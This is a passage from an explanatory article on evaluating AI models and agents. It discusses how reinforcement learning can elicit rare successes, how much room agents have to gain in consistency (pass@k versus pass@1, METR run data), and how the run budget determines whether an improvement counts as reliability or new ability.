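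In theory, elicitation alone could greatly raise any success rate that starts above zero. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A success probability of one in a thousand then becomes 96%, and one in a million becomes 2%, but a probability of zero doesn't change.

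A user would see the jump from 0.1% to 96% as a new ability, while Li and Liu would call it elicitation if the budget allowed a few thousand attempts. The formula is also consistent with Zhou's explanation of the losses. Under the formula, unlimited attempts at each training problem would raise every success probability between 0 and 1, so the losses must come from using small groups of attempts. Real training also departs from the formula in other ways, and Yuan and colleagues used no such penalty.

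Li and Liu describe accessible support as a way of diagnosing gains, with no single correct method of measuring it, so it can't settle a disputed case by itself. It is mainly useful for making people state their assumptions. "RLVR taught the model to solve this problem" might mean that the original model failed in one attempt, in 256 attempts, or even with help from a search program, and these are very different claims.

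### How much room consistency gains have

Suppose a modification made an agent succeed every time on each task it previously solved at least once in k runs, and changed nothing else. Its pass@1 would rise to the old pass@k, so the room for gains in consistency is pass@k minus pass@1. For the original agent in the opening example, that is 15 points at k = 10.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time, and 83 never. Its overall success rate was 19.5%. If it had always solved the 45 tasks it solved at least once, that rate would have been 35.2%, a gain of almost 16 points. The Qwen model that Li and colleagues tested solved 89.4% of its business tasks at least once in twenty runs, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 38 points.

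METR's data seem at first to leave less room for gains from reliability. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the model is certain to succeed or certain to fail in those cases, making it more consistent can change results only in the other 17%. Even raising its average success rate there from 50% to 100% would raise pass@1 by only 8.5 percentage points.

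There are several reasons not to trust that figure. Zhao reports that METR's current data set has 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. If these cover the same 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, each model has on average only about four runs per task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task succeeds in all four runs 66% of the time. Even one with a 50% chance gets four identical results 12.5% of the time.

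An agent could therefore look almost perfectly consistent when it isn't. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.95 on half of the tasks and 0.05 on the other half. About 81% of its groups of four runs would be unanimous, close to the 83% in METR's data, although no task is certain to succeed or certain to fail. On a task from the easier half, it would succeed 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. With eight runs per task, the unanimous share would fall to 66%, so an agent's apparent consistency depends heavily on the number of runs.

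The 83% also combines weak and strong models with tasks of every length, from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Early models fail all of the long tasks and recent ones solve all of the short ones, so many sets of runs are unanimous, but those sets give little information about tasks that a given model solves only some of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 had mixed results about a third of the time, so there is probably much more room for consistency to improve there than in the data as a whole.

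Nguyen and Fithian use the same correlation for every model to account for agreement between runs. This improves their estimates of time horizons, since an evaluator learns little more from ten runs that always agree than from one. They didn't intend the correlation to measure how much a particular model could gain from greater consistency, and because it is the same for every model, it can't show that one is more consistent than another. A broken task or a faulty marking program would also make runs agree.

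For work with graded results, evaluators can compare the spread of scores within and between tasks. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) did this with OpenAI's Astra Max, running each of 29 scientific tasks five times. The standard deviation was 0.150 between runs of the same task and 0.219 between the averages of different tasks. After a correction for the small number of runs, differences between runs account for about a third of the total variance. The coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* had almost the same share, 34%. Both agents clearly have room to become more consistent, though neither figure shows that this would be easy.

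### Where the budget draws the line

How much of an improvement counts as reliability depends on the number of runs, even when the evaluator knows every success probability exactly. For example, if a modification improves 40 out of 100 tasks and adds 13 points to pass@1, the number of runs affects how many of those 13 points count as reliability.

| Tasks | Change in p | Points added to pass@1 | Kind of gain at 10 runs | Kind of gain at 1,000 runs |
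|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 | Reliability | Reliability |
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.41 | 4 | Mostly ability | Reliability |
| 10 | 0 to 0.3 | 3 | Ability | Ability |

With ten runs per task, the original agent would solve only about one of the ten tasks with p = 0.01, so the evaluator would credit roughly half of the improvement to new ability. With 1,000 runs, it would solve all ten, and the share credited to new ability would fall to less than a quarter, even though the modification is the same.

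The changes in p depend on the two agents, the tasks, the marking and the sampling settings. Whether a change counts as "more reliable" or "more able" also depends on the chosen budget of runs. Many changes get the same label under any sensible budget, so the distinction isn't arbitrary. An agent that goes from 14 to 19 correct refunds in 20 has become more reliable, whether the evaluator allows ten runs or a thousand. An agent that can open web pages once it is given a browser has gained an ability, because the old version couldn't have opened them in any number of runs.

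The disagreement is about tasks that an agent solves very rarely, and fields differ on when such a task counts as solvable. Mathematics researchers can run 256 attempts or more, and at 256 a problem with p = 0.01 has a 92% chance of counting as solvable. Evaluators of agents often stop at three to twenty runs because each one can take hours and millions of tokens, so to most of them the same success rate would look like inability. A claim that RLVR adds no ability to a mathematics model therefore can't be applied to agents without restating it for a number of attempts that agents' users could run.

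Sorting tasks by their old success rate creates the same selection bias as using past runs to choose which tasks to delegate. Zhou avoided this bias by using one set of runs to sort the problems and another to measure the original model's scores. Duan repeated the main comparison with separate baseline runs, and the estimated ceiling on prediction fell from about 0.9 to between 0.80 and 0.84.
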